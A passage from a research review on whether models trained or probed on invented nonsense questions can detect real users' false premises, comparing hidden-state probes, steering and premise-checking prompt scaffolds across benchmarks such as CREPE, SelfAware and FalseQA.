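| Liang and colleagues | A dozen datasets, including FalseQA and (QA)²; mathematics problems | The same datasets; SelfAware; Abstain-QA | Partly. (QA)² was also in the training, and SelfAware's unanswerable questions, from question-and-answer sites, mostly ask about things nobody can know. |
| Li and Gu | One payphone problem | Mathematics, history and science problems | No |
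| Trust-Align 3B, tested by Thakur and colleagues | Answering only from retrieved documents | Generated questions about Minecraft | No |
| An and Xu | Simple factual questions | Natural Questions and three other sets | Yes, but few of them have false premises. |

A limited search of recent preprints found no study that trains a model on invented terms or nonsense and then tests it on CREPE, (QA)² or chat logs. Such a study may exist, and AI companies may have run unpublished tests. There is little reason to assume the results would be good, since in Wang and colleagues' comparison of methods, a fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B clearly corrected 17 percent of CREPE's false premises, while the ordinary model clearly corrected 25 percent.

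Researchers could test for transfer by fine-tuning one copy of a model on FalseQA and another on ordinary question answering, then testing both on CREPE. Both datasets are public, and the training would take little compute. Li and Gu changed a small model's behavior with only ten updates.

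## Probes of hidden states: what the two kinds of question share

Researchers can test without a training experiment whether the same internal signal is present for both constructed nonsense and real misconceptions, by fitting a probe on one kind of question and applying it to the other. Wagner's study comes closest to this test, but it connects invented names and real false premises only through a third kind of question. It finds a modest shared signal in small models.

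### Fitting a probe and testing it elsewhere

A hidden state h is a list of numbers, 2,304 of them in the case of Gemma 2 2B. Researchers usually take the one at the end of the prompt, when the model has processed the whole question but has not begun to answer. A logistic probe converts it to a probability that the question is unanswerable:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here w·h is the weighted sum of the activations and b is the constant. A program adjusts w and b until p is high for the unanswerable questions in the training set and low for the answerable ones.

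A simpler method uses only averages. It subtracts the mean hidden state of the answerable questions from that of the unanswerable ones, which gives a direction v. The score s of a new question is how far its hidden state lies along that direction:

v = mean(h, unanswerable) − mean(h, answerable)

s = h·v / |v|

where |v| is the length of v. Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, and the means are (4, 5) for unanswerable questions and (1, 1) for answerable ones. Then v is (3, 4) and its length is 5. The two means score 6.4 and 1.4, so a natural threshold is halfway between them, at 3.9. A new question with the hidden state (3, 2) scores 3.4, and the detector calls it answerable.

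Lavi, Milo and Geva used this second method in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*. They fitted directions on questions that come with a passage, where a question is unanswerable if the passage lacks the answer. On the dataset that supplied the training questions, a logistic probe detected slightly more unanswerable questions than the direction did. On other datasets of the same type, the probe's detection rate fell by 30 percent on average, compared with 7 percent for the direction. The probe had probably fitted peculiarities of its training questions.

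A test of transfer therefore has to use the probe without refitting it. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, freeze a probe's weights and the scaling of the activations before they apply it to a new dataset. Otherwise, a probe's failure to generalise can go unnoticed. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), Levinstein and Herrmann found in earlier work that probes for whether a statement is true failed on changes as simple as negation. A probe that had picked up truth itself would still work when someone adds "not" to a sentence, so these had probably picked up something that only accompanied truth in their training statements.

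### How SelfAware's wording gives it away

Wagner trained his main probes on SelfAware, a benchmark that Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* They took 1,032 unanswerable questions from websites such as Quora and HowStuffWorks, and 2,337 answerable ones from three existing datasets of factual questions. When they sorted a sample of 100 unanswerable questions by type, about a quarter were matters of taste, another quarter had no scientific consensus, and most of the rest were philosophical or about the future. Few of them contain an invented term or a plain factual mistake, so SelfAware is neither constructed nonsense nor a collection of natural misconceptions.

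Its two halves are also worded differently, and a detector that only counts words can use the difference. Suppose the detector scores each question by counting how often "we", "you", "will" or "would" appears in it. The first four questions below are Yin and colleagues' examples of unanswerable questions, and the last three are ordinary factual questions made up for comparison.

| Question | Answerable? | Score |
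|---|---|---|
| Are we alone in the universe, or will we discover alien life at some point? | No | 3 |
| Would you rather be shot into space or explore the deepest depths of the sea? | No | 2 |
| What will the fastest form of transportation be in 2050? | No | 1 |
| How come god was born from nothingness? | No | 0 |
| Who founded Google? | Yes | 0 |
| In which city did John Lennon die? | Yes | 0 |
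| What is the capital of France? | Yes | 0 |

Each of the twelve pairs has one unanswerable and one answerable question. The unanswerable question scores higher in nine pairs and ties in three. A tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 10.5/12, or 0.875. By coincidence, that is close to the 0.87 that Wagner's real word classifier scored on SelfAware.

The same detector fails on the CREPE question "How exactly is current stored in power plants?" It scores this question 0, the same score it would give "How exactly does current flow through power plants?", because the choice of common words doesn't distinguish the mistaken question from the sound one.

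Testing on a second dataset does not necessarily expose such a cue. Kamiński and colleagues trained their own word classifier, which had no access to a language model, and it scored 0.94 on SelfAware. It also transferred between SelfAware and KUQ, another collection of questions that nobody can answer, at 0.89 to 0.91. Both benchmarks take their answerable questions from factual quizzes and their unanswerable ones from elsewhere, so similar wording separates the two kinds of question in both. A probe's transfer between these benchmarks would therefore be little evidence that it detected more than wording.

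Research on detecting false answers has had a similar problem. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, found that four of six popular test sets put both the right and the wrong answer into the prompt. On one of these sets, a simple measure of text similarity reached an AUROC of 0.98. On a set where models had written their answers freely from retrieved documents, all 22 detection methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57. (Two probes did well on another such set, reaching about 0.91, so the method itself is not at fault.)

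### From SelfAware to Reddit

Wagner tested five open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. He gave most of them 150 answerable and 150 unanswerable questions from SelfAware. From CREPE he used 500 sound questions and 500 with false premises, none longer than 300 characters. He also wrote factual questions about made-up countries and paired them with the same questions about well-known real countries, but tested these only on Gemma 2 2B. The table gives AUROCs, with a range where he tested all five models.

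| Detector | SelfAware | Made-up countries | CREPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words of the question | 0.87 | Not reported | 0.59 |
| Model's confidence in its answer | 0.54–0.67 | 0.90 | 0.50–0.58 |
| Asking the model whether it can answer correctly | 0.59–0.88 | Not reported | 0.54–0.66 |
| Logistic probe trained on the same dataset | 0.97–0.99 | Not reported | 0.69–0.73 |
| Difference of means from the same dataset | Not reported | Not reported | 0.74–0.78 |
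| Logistic probe trained on SelfAware | – | 0.76 | 0.65–0.70 |

The near-perfect scores on SelfAware are due in large part to the wording of its questions. On CREPE, where the same sort of people wrote both kinds of question, the probes' lead over random guessing is less than half as large. They still score higher than the word classifier, so the hidden states contain some information about false premises that a list of words lacks. The difference of means does better than the logistic probe on CREPE, perhaps because about 500 training questions are few for a method with thousands of adjustable weights.

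The best evidence for a shared signal is that a probe trained on SelfAware scores 0.65 to 0.70 on CREPE. That is close to what a probe trained on CREPE achieves, although SelfAware's questions have little in common with CREPE's Reddit questions. But the test has only about 250 questions of each kind, which gives each figure a margin of error of about ±0.05, and all five models read the same questions. The lead over the word classifier's 0.59 is therefore real but small. Because a probe can carry surface cues from one dataset to another, a more direct control would be to train the word classifier on SelfAware too and test it on CREPE. Wagner doesn't report this.

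A detector with an AUROC in this range would work poorly. Suppose the scores of sound and false-premise questions follow bell curves of equal width, and the threshold is set to catch half of the false premises. At an AUROC of 0.67, the detector would also flag about 27 percent of sound questions. Among 100 chat questions, 13 of them with false premises, it would correctly flag six or seven and wrongly flag 23. At an AUROC of 0.98, a threshold that catches half of the false premises would wrongly flag less than one.

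Some of the shortfall comes from CREPE's disputable labels, which would keep even a perfect detector of false premises below 1.0. A linear probe can also miss information that the model stores in a more complicated form or computes only while writing its answer.

The threshold is another problem, which AUROC doesn't show because it only compares scores with one another. When Lavi and colleagues applied their directions to CREPE with the original thresholds, the F1 scores were between 36 and 46 percent. They reached the 59 to 62 percent mentioned earlier only after resetting the threshold using labeled CREPE questions, which a developer who had only nonsense questions couldn't do.

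### The missing link between invented names and real mistakes

Wagner also trained a probe on the made-up countries and applied it to SelfAware, where it scored 0.64. He does not report its score on CREPE, which would most directly test whether a signal for constructed nonsense detects natural misconceptions. His results link the countries to SelfAware and SelfAware to CREPE, but they don't establish that the countries are linked to CREPE.

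Two directions can each be similar to a third without being similar to each other. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Suppose the SelfAware direction has a cosine of 0.6, an angle of about 53 degrees, with both the countries direction and the CREPE direction. Those two directions could be identical, or they could lie on opposite sides of the SelfAware direction, about 106 degrees apart, with a cosine of −0.28. In the second case, a question that scored higher on the countries probe would tend to score slightly lower on the CREPE probe.

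There is some reason to expect a weak connection. Invented names are a problem mainly because the model has no facts about them, and SelfAware's probe does not seem to measure whether the model lacks an answer. Wagner divided the answerable questions into those a model got right and those it got wrong. On a standardized scale where high scores mean "answerable", Gemma's average probe score was 0.90 for questions it got right, 0.86 for those it got wrong and −0.90 for unanswerable ones. The probe therefore gives similar scores to factual questions that Gemma can and can't answer.

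### Why hesitation over a strange name doesn't help with a familiar error

Confidence differs most between the two kinds of question. One of Wagner's two measures of it is the average logarithm of the probability the model gave each word piece of its answer. A three-piece answer with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 has an average of about −0.14. With probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the average is about −1.17, which indicates much less confidence.

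Confidence measures how predictable an answer is. It drops when Gemma 2 2B has to name the capital of a country that doesn't exist, because the model has seen no text that makes one name much more likely than the rest, so the probability spreads over many candidates. But an answer that follows from a common mistake can be very predictable. When asked how power plants store current, for example, the model can write a misleading explanation in which every word is probable, since batteries, reservoirs and turbines are all likely words in a passage about electricity.

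Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found part of the mechanism behind hesitation. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a hidden state into thousands of features, with only a few active at a time. In Gemma 2 models, one feature is active on names the model can recall facts about, such as the film "12 Angry Men". Another is active on names it can't, such as the made-up film "20 Angry Men" or the made-up basketball player Wilson Brown. Both features work for players, films, cities and songs.

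These features also affect what the model does. When the researchers increased the "unknown" feature in Gemma 2 2B, the model refused nearly all of 100 questions about unfamiliar names, and even one about a famous basketball player. When they removed the feature's direction from the model's weights, the model refused much less often. Increasing the "known" feature made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown.

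In "When did Zuckerberg start Google?", both names are famous, so we expect the "known" feature to be active and the "unknown" one inactive. The error is in the relation between the names, which neither feature tracks. If anything, two familiar names should make a confident answer more likely.

The invented names in such experiments can be very easy to spot. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B 50 questions about invented things, such as the capital of "Norlandia", and 50 about real ones. A probe separated the two sets perfectly from the fifth of the model's 26 layers onward. But the researchers could classify 83 percent of the questions correctly from the name's embedding, the list of numbers that the model looks up for each piece of text before it does any computation. Embeddings of unfamiliar names had smaller magnitudes. This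 surface cue would not flag the question about power plants, because every word in it is familiar.

Galeone and colleagues also found that the signal is a matter of degree. One component of the model separated common real things from obscure real ones at 0.993, so it seems to track how familiar a name is to the model, not whether the thing exists. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), a study of a Polish family of models, found that models recognize a name long before they have reliable facts about it. At that stage, the name is too familiar to trigger hesitation, but the model doesn't have the facts to correct a user's mistake.

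Even hesitation over unfamiliar things is less dependable than the result for made-up countries suggests. In another of Wagner's tests, features of Gemma's hidden states scored 0.98 at detecting real but obscure countries, such as Nauru, on questions about capitals, while the model's output confidence scored only 0.55. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, a 2026 audit of a language model that runs on people's own devices, found that the model rarely hesitates. It made up answers to 69 percent of 110 false-premise questions, including ones about things that don't exist, compared with roughly 26 percent for Gemma models and 13 percent for Llama models. On ordinary factual questions, the audited model's confidence was close to 100 percent whether it was right or wrong.

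### Different reasons for having no answer

Kamiński and colleagues grouped questions by why they are unanswerable, then tested probes within and between groups on six open models with 8 to 31 billion parameters. The first group contains mathematics problems that leave out a necessary quantity. The second contains questions about a passage that lacks the information they ask for. The third contains questions from SelfAware and KUQ that nobody can answer.

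Probes transferred well within the first two groups, scoring 0.77 to 0.97 between two sets of mathematics problems and 0.77 to 0.90 between two sets of passages. Surface cues can't explain much of this, because one set in each group consists of near-identical pairs, on which a word classifier did no better than guessing. Transfer between mathematics and one of the passage sets ranged from 0.38 to 0.94, depending on the model and direction. Probes trained on SelfAware scored only 0.46 to 0.57 on one of the mathematics sets, although they were almost perfect on SelfAware itself.

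Kamiński and colleagues then predicted each hidden state from the words of the question, subtracted the prediction and fitted the probes to what was left. On the same mathematics problems, SelfAware's probes now scored between 0.53 and 0.80, and above 0.65 in three of the six models. Surface cues can therefore mask a shared signal as well as create the appearance of one, so the earlier scores don't establish that models represent each reason separately. The researchers consider the question unresolved, which seems right.

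None of the study's datasets contains false premises, so it doesn't directly test misconceptions. It still suggests that easy transfer from nonsense to misconceptions is less likely, because the two kinds of question are flawed in different ways.

Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, studied questions that a formal rule makes impossible. They asked models for the cotangent of −540 degrees, which is undefined, or for the result of a line of code that can only produce an error. Each impossible question has an answerable partner about the same operation. Across 11 models with between 1.7 and 70 billion parameters, a difference-of-means direction separated the two kinds with an average AUROC of 0.939. (They first removed the main ways in which answerable prompts differ from one another, which raised the average from 0.907.)

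Du and Hu also applied the direction from the mathematics problems to the false-premise questions in FalseQA. Across eight models from an earlier round of experiments, the AUROC ranged from 0.59 to 0.90. They treat this only as a test of where their findings stop applying, and don't claim that impossible sums and false premises are the same problem. The upper end of the range is encouraging for transfer between kinds of constructed question. But FalseQA's premises are obviously wrong, so a model may respond to a question about how long the Sun has been transparent much as it responds to an impossible sum. The belief that power plants store current isn't obviously wrong in that way.

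### Detecting a problem without acting on it

The models Du and Hu tested often answered impossible questions. For four of these models, only 184 of the 386 replies counted (48 percent) acknowledged that the problem had no valid answer. Gemma 2 2B also made up answers to about 70 percent of Galeone and colleagues' questions about invented things, even though a probe could identify such questions without error.

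Both teams looked for an explanation in the angle between two directions, one that detects the problem and one linked to refusing. Du and Hu took their refusal direction from how models respond to harmful requests, and found that its cosine with the direction for impossible questions averaged only 0.087. They conclude that the models recognize the impossibility but that the recognition doesn't reach the mechanism for refusing. However, a request for bomb-making instructions and a request for an undefined cotangent call for different replies, so there was little reason to expect the same mechanism to handle both. A direction that separates impossible questions the model flagged from those it answered is a better comparison, and there the cosine averaged about 0.40, a partial match. Galeone and colleagues warn that the angle doesn't predict whether a direction can control a model's behavior.

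Steering tests that directly. Researchers add a multiple α of a direction, scaled to length 1, to the hidden state while the model generates its reply:

h′ = h + αv / |v|

Substituting h′ into the formula for the score s gives s + α. Every question's score rises by the same amount, so their order stays the same. Steering along a detection direction therefore works much like lowering a detector's threshold. It can make a model object more often, but it doesn't make the model better at telling which questions it should object to.

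Lavi and colleagues' results fit this. At the strongest setting, their models abstained on 96.8 percent of unanswerable questions and 95.2 percent of answerable ones. Du and Hu could shift Mistral 7B's behavior both ways. Adding the direction increased how often the model treated sound coding questions as invalid by 35 percentage points more than adding a random direction did. Subtracting it made the model answer many impossible questions that it had previously flagged, a difference of 44 points. Other models were harder to control, and several produced repetitive or meaningless text when the push was strong.

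A lower threshold is still useful if the two kinds of question are far apart. Galeone and colleagues found a direction, 15 degrees from their detector's, that made Gemma refuse 73 percent of questions about obviously invented names and 60 percent about more plausible ones, such as the "Treaty of Valmora". With it, Gemma wrongly refused only one of 55 real questions. The two kinds of question overlap heavily on CREPE, so the same method would probably cause many false challenges there. Wagner also tried a more selective approach, using a probe to decide which questions get a premise check.

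At least these models therefore seem to fail at different points on constructed nonsense and natural misconceptions. With nonsense, the signal is often clear but the model doesn't act on it, so training it to do so could bring large gains. A model that learned from nonsense to act on such signals would also correct some more real mistakes, but it would have few reliable signals to act on because they are weak for misconceptions.

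### Small open models and frontier models

Reading hidden states requires access to a model's internals, and outside researchers usually have that only for open models. Wagner ran his whole study on a laptop, and his largest model has 14 billion parameters. Transfer from SelfAware to CREPE rose only from 0.65 in the smallest model to 0.70 in the largest, a difference within the margin of error. His probes that predict whether an answer will be correct improved much more, from about 0.6 in the two smallest models to between 0.80 and 0.88 in the three larger ones. He therefore declines to predict what would happen at 70 billion parameters or more.

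There is evidence that stronger models do better on the same kind of question. In Wang and colleagues' test, Gemini 3 Flash clearly corrected 71 percent of CREPE's false premises and wrongly challenged almost none of the sound questions. If we treat its objections as a yes-or-no detector, the AUROC is (1 + 0.71 − 0) / 2, or about 0.86, well above any of Wagner's probes on CREPE. The samples and the grading differ, and Gemini may find some errors only while composing its reply. Still, to do this well, it must get better information about false premises than these probes could find in the small models. Nobody outside Google can check whether it uses the same signal for invented names.

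## Prompts and pipelines that check premises

Developers often can't retrain a model or read its hidden states, but they can add a scaffold that checks questions for false premises before the model answers. These scaffolds raise the share of false premises that models correct on several benchmarks, but they also make models challenge true premises. The gains are usually much larger on generated questions than on Reddit users' questions.

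### Four scaffolds and one question about pencils

One real user asked, "When did they stop using lead in pencils?" Pencils never contained lead, but people still call their graphite cores "lead", so the mistake is easy to make.

The simplest scaffold is an instruction. One version tells the model to look for factual errors in the question, point out any it finds, and otherwise answer normally. A stricter version first has the model answer yes or no to whether the question contains a false assumption. If the model answers yes, a second prompt states that the question contains at least one false assumption and has the model explain it. The second prompt doesn't let the model reverse its first answer, so a mistaken yes forces it to challenge a question that has no false assumption.

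A second scaffold splits the work into steps, as Kim, Pavlick and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Which Linguist Invented the Lightbulb?* Their program used grammar to list a question's premises, compared each with a Wikipedia article, and wrote an explanation if one failed. Language models can now do all three steps. Wang and Blanco (2025), in *Identifying and Answering Questions with False Assumptions*, had GPT-4o break the pencil question into three premises:

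1. Pencils were once made using lead. (False)
2. Pencils no longer contain lead. (True)
3. There was a specific time when people stopped using lead in pencils. (False)

The question counts as sound only if every premise passes, so its verdict is the product of the premise verdicts (1 for true, 0 for false), here 0 × 1 × 0 = 0. GPT-4o found an average of 4.7 premises per question. If a checker accepts 90 percent of true premises and its errors are independent, it accepts a sound question with five premises only 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵).

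*PreWoMe* (2023) adds a step between the premises and the answer, in which the model writes feedback on the question ("pencils never contained lead") and a plan for the reply ("explain the name, then say what the core is made of"). The model then uses both to write the answer. If the feedback is wrong, the answer can repeat the error.

The third scaffold, retrieval, gives the checker evidence. Wang and Blanco searched Wikipedia and kept up to ten relevant sentences, one of which states that lead has not been used for writing. In *Don't Let It Hallucinate*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2025) rewrite the question in a logical form, check its premises against retrieved sources, and add the verdicts to the prompt before the model answers. Retrieval can return irrelevant evidence, which accounted for about a quarter of the errors Wang and Blanco examined. For "How to open the door in the house?", their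 search returned a sentence about open houses held by landlords.

Finally, a program can search for a good instruction. The method in *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) starts with a plain prompt and tries it on a few training questions. If the model gives a date for the end of lead pencils, an evaluator returns a low score and a written comment explaining the error. A second model reads the prompt, the reply and the comment, and rewrites the prompt, perhaps adding a rule that, when asked for a date, the model should first check that the event happened. If the new prompt does better on the same questions, the program scores it on a larger set and adds it to a pool of prompts.

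The program chooses the next prompt to rewrite from those with the best score on at least one question. A prompt that is best on six questions is twice as likely to be chosen as one that is best on three. Useful but specialized prompts can therefore still be chosen. When the budget runs out, the program returns the prompt with the best average score. In one of Agrawal and colleagues' examples, a single line grew into a page of detailed instructions.

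### More corrections and more false challenges

Wang and colleagues tried these scaffolds on Gemini 3 Flash and their four small open models. They used questions from (QA)², CREPE, the Wikidata part of Syn-(QA)², and Cancer-Myth, a set of generated questions about cancer that doctors checked.

The table gives Gemini's results without web search or retrieved passages. As in the earlier comparison of the five models, the first number is the percentage of false premises Gemini clearly corrected, and the second is the percentage of sound questions it wrongly challenged.

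| Method | (QA)² | CREPE | Syn-(QA)² | Cancer-Myth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 84 / 2 | 71 / 0 | 76 / 8 | 29 / 0 |
| Instruction to look for errors | 88 / 10 | 59 / 5 | 95 / 29 | 54 / 27 |
| Yes-or-no check first | 97 / 86 | 83 / 60 | 88 / 50 | 92 / 95 |
| Extract premises and check each | 88 / 8 | 72 / 4 | 93 / 27 | 57 / 32 |
| PreWoMe | 90 / 8 | 72 / 2 | 95 / 23 | 88 / 38 |
| GEPA, tuned on false premises only | 82 / 2 | 83 / 14 | 95 / 35 | 97 / 75 |
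| GEPA, tuned on both kinds | 84 / 2 | 82 / 11 | 94 / 28 | 50 / 3 |

Methods that correct more false premises generally challenge more true ones. In the most extreme case, the yes-or-no check caught 97 percent of the false premises in (QA)² but also rejected 86 percent of the questions with true premises. It would have ranked first on a benchmark that contained only false-premise questions.

The two GEPA rows show how much depends on what the program optimizes. On Cancer-Myth, tuning on false premises alone produced a prompt that challenged three-quarters of the sound questions. Tuning on both kinds raised corrections from 29 to 50 percent and cost only three false challenges per hundred sound questions. (Gemini wrote the feedback during tuning and also graded the final replies, so some of the gain could come from fitting its own taste.)

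The Qwen 2.5 7B that Wang and colleagues fine-tuned with Hu and colleagues' recipe for FalseQA did worse than the ordinary model on CREPE. On Cancer-Myth, without retrieved passages, it corrected 89 percent of the false premises, up from 1 percent, but it wrongly challenged every sound question.

The training data probably explains this. Cancer-Myth has no reference answers for its sound questions, so the researchers used science exam questions as the sound examples. In training, every question about cancer had a false premise and every exam question was sound. The model could choose the right response by topic alone, and the test results are what we would expect if it did. The topic is the same kind of surface cue as the word "How" in the GPT-3 prompt of 2020.

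### The price of a false challenge

Whether a scaffold is worth using depends on how many real questions have false premises. Suppose a scaffold raises F, the average grade on false-premise questions, by 1.5 points and lowers T, the average on sound ones, by 0.4. The table applies Wang and colleagues' weighting, V = 0.13 × F + 0.87 × T, and then a share of 25 percent instead of 13. The grades are invented:

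| | F | T | V if 13% have false premises | V if 25% do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 3.0 | 4.8 | 4.57 | 4.35 |
| With the scaffold | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.41 | 4.43 |

When 13 percent of questions have false premises, the scaffold makes the model worse overall, although its gain on those questions is almost four times its loss on sound ones. Sound questions make up the other 87 percent, so offsetting each point lost on them takes a gain of 0.87 / 0.13, or about 6.7 points, on false-premise questions. Offsetting the loss of 0.4 would take a gain of 2.7, but F can rise by only 2.0 before it reaches the maximum of 5.

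The result changes at 25 percent, the share Yu and colleagues found on Reddit. With these invented numbers, the break-even point is 21 percent, at the upper end of the range consistent with a sample of 100 questions. The estimate therefore matters, and the small sample is not its only limitation.

The sample came from WildChat messages that ended in a question mark, so it leaves out false beliefs in requests without one. The annotators also discarded questions they couldn't judge, including those that required specialist knowledge, where users may be wrong most often. Wang and colleagues warn that the share may be higher in medicine and law.

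Their 13 percent isn't comparable to the 21 percent they contrast it with, which is Kim and colleagues' estimate of how many *unanswerable* questions in Natural Questions had a premise that the linked Wikipedia article didn't support. About half of the questions in that dataset are unanswerable, so the share of all questions is about 11 percent, and some of those unsupported premises may be true.

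For the worst scaffolds, the exact share of questions with false premises hardly matters. On CREPE, the yes-or-no check raised Gemini's F from 3.86 to 4.34 but lowered its T from 5.00 to 2.89, so V fell from 4.85 to 3.08. The check would raise V only if about four in five questions or more had false premises.

Asking the question alone scored best overall under this weighting, but not in every setting. On Cancer-Myth, GEPA tuned on both kinds of question scored 4.65, about the same as the 4.63 for the question alone. On Syn-(QA)², PreWoMe raised Gemma 4 E4B's score from about 3.1 to 3.7. When asked directly, Gemma had responded to half of the sound questions by expressing doubt instead of answering, and it answered many more with PreWoMe.

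### Why true premises fail the check

To find out which step goes wrong, Wang and colleagues skipped the extraction step and gave the checkers premises that they already knew to be true or false. The table shows results without extended reasoning:

| Checker | Syn-(QA)²: false premises rejected | Syn-(QA)²: true premises accepted | Cancer-Myth: false premises rejected | Cancer-Myth: true premises accepted |
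|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, web search | 93.7% | 76.3% | 96% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, no evidence | 92.3% | 74.0% | 93% | 33% |
| Llama 3 8B, four passages | 95.0% | 44.3% | 94% | 42% |
| Gemma 4 E4B, no evidence | 98.0% | 9.0% | 98% | 23% |
| A program that always answers "false" | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Gemma scored 98 percent because it rejected nearly everything, as the last row shows. Even Gemini with web search rejected almost a quarter of the true premises in Syn-(QA)². With four retrieved passages, more reasoning reduced the share of true premises that Gemini accepted from 68 to 53 percent.

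Wang and colleagues blame checkers that reject whatever they can't prove. Their prompt probably makes this worse by allowing only the words "true" and "false". A model with no information about an obscure person's relatives can't label a premise about them as unknown. Kim and colleagues' original design labeled such a premise "not verifiable" and gave the user a reply citing insufficient evidence for it. Five raters compared replies to 100 unanswerable questions and preferred this kind of explanation to a bare statement that the question was unanswerable.

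The 31 percent figure for Cancer-Myth probably overstates the problem. In one sound question, an oncologist has advised a pregnant woman with breast cancer to end her pregnancy. The annotators turned this into the premise that ending the pregnancy "is recommended for breast cancer treatment". A checker should reject that as a general claim, but the question was sound because it described one doctor's advice to one patient, and the checker never saw that context. When Gemini extracted its own premises and checked them with web search, it wrongly challenged 37 percent of the sound questions. That is still far too many, but well below the 69 percent of true premises that it rejected here.

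### The same scaffold on generated and real questions

Both sets in that analysis consist of generated questions. On Reddit questions, Gemini's pipeline failed in a different way. The next table compares the question alone with the pipeline that extracts premises and checks each one, again without retrieved passages:

| Model | Syn-(QA)²: false premises corrected | Syn-(QA)²: sound questions challenged | CREPE: false premises corrected | CREPE: sound questions challenged |
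|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76% → 93% | 8% → 27% | 71% → 72% | 0% → 4% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 44% → 81% | 21% → 56% | 43% → 33% | 2% → 8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 60% → 85% | 31% → 91% | 19% → 35% | 2% → 72% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 73% → 84% | 37% → 63% | 24% → 23% | 2% → 7% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 65% → 73% | 57% → 86% | 32% → 31% | 2% → 25% |

All five models corrected more false premises in the generated questions, by 8 to 37 points. On CREPE, only Llama gained more than a point, and it did so by challenging nearly three-quarters of the sound questions. Three models corrected fewer false premises than before. A developer who tuned this pipeline on generated questions would therefore expect an improvement that real users like these would not get. (On (QA)²'s search queries, which often state their premises, the results fell between the two for most models.)

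The pipeline rarely challenged sound questions on CREPE, so an overly harsh checker can't explain Gemini's result there. More likely, the false premise never reached the checker, or the checker judged it true. Wang and Blanco give the example "How can we see the moon in the middle of the day?" Checking the obvious premise finds nothing wrong, because the moon is visible by day. The mistake is the unstated belief that the moon should appear only at night. Wang and Blanco checked samples of the premises GPT-4o extracted and found at least 95 percent correct on every dataset, but they couldn't measure how many it had missed because nobody has a complete list.

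Their own results give another comparison of real and constructed questions. They gave GPT-4o retrieved evidence and asked it whether questions from (QA)² and FalseQA contained false assumptions. Its accuracy and the published split of its errors imply that it missed about 4 percent of the false premises in FalseQA but 23 percent of those in (QA)²'s real search queries. It wrongly flagged a similar share of sound questions in each, 29 and 25 percent, so the method was about equally cautious on both sets.

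Wang and Blanco also ran a small transfer experiment of the kind missing from research on training chatbots. They trained RoBERTa, a classifier with 355 million parameters, to label questions as sound or not. After training on FalseQA, it correctly labeled 71 percent of FalseQA's test questions but only 56 percent of (QA)², where guessing gives 50. Training on CREPE gave 50 percent on FalseQA, so nothing transferred in that direction. This is direct evidence that a classifier can learn FalseQA without learning much about real users' mistakes. It is weak evidence about chatbots, because RoBERTa contains far less knowledge than a modern chatbot and doesn't write answers.

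Prompts don't seem to make plausible errors as easy to detect as obvious ones either. *From Passive Response to Proactive Correction* (2026) tested four models on 199 items with a plain prompt, a prompt warning that the question might contain errors, and a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning. With all three, the models generally detected contradictions within a question more easily than plausible-sounding false premises.

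Models can detect faulty premises in constructed questions while rarely objecting to sound ones. In *RPCBench* (2026), a benchmark of requests for recommendations, 11 models answered 400 pairs of requests that differed only in one faulty premise. They detected 49 percent of the faults and objected to 0.55 percent of the sound requests. Both requests in a pair came with the same visible context, which may have let the models check a premise without recalling obscure facts.

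### Letting a probe decide when to check

If a model can't tell which premises are false, an instruction to challenge them will mostly make it object more often. Wagner tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with 120 false-premise questions and 120 sound ones from CREPE. When told to point out any false assumption briefly instead of answering, the model challenged 74 percent of the false premises and 57 percent of the sound questions. For example, it wrongly denied that Neosporin, an antibiotic ointment, is an antibiotic.

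Wagner then gave the instruction only with the 35 percent of questions that a probe of the model's hidden states flagged as most suspicious. The model answered the rest normally. As a control, he also gave the instruction with a random 35 percent.

| Who gets the instruction? | Llama 3.1 8B: false premises / sound questions challenged | Qwen 2.5 7B: false premises / sound questions challenged |
|---|---|---|
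| No question | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Every question | 74% / 57% | 76% / 78% |
| A random 35 percent | 26% / 20% | 27% / 27% |
| The 35 percent the probe selects | 42% / 14% | 41% / 16% |

The probe helps, since it beats random selection on both measures in both models. The zeros in the first row are less informative because Wagner asked for answers of a few words, cut them off after 24 word pieces, and counted only explicit denials, which left little room for a correction.

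He writes that the probe "roughly triples challenge precision", but his figures show a smaller gain. In his balanced sample, the share of Llama's challenges that are right rises from 56 to 75 percent. If only 13 percent of questions have false premises, it rises from about 16 to 31 percent. Out of 100 questions in that mix, the probe would reduce Llama's wrong challenges from 50 to 12, but also its right ones from about ten to five or six.

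A reply can rightly challenge a premise and still give a wrong correction. Wagner used a language model to compare the replies with CREPE's reference corrections, and this check confirmed only 53 percent of Llama's explicit challenges to false premises. Some of the rest were confident errors, and others were probably good corrections that the check missed.

Wagner trained this probe on other CREPE questions, so the experiment doesn't test whether a probe trained on constructed nonsense could be used to choose which questions to check. His SelfAware probe was only slightly worse at detecting CREPE's false premises in Llama (AUROC 0.67 versus 0.73), so it might work nearly as well for this purpose, but he doesn't report trying it.

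## Medical questions: invented details, cancer myths and real patients

In medicine, researchers have tested models on invented diseases, on generated questions based on real myths, and on questions from real patients. A few models took more than one of these tests, so we can see whether those that accept an invented disease also accept a patient's mistake. Medicine also changes what counts as a good reply, because a patient still has a lump or a sore toe after a model corrects her, whereas someone who learns that "fiduciary intensity" means nothing can drop the question.

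### One invented detail in a patient's case

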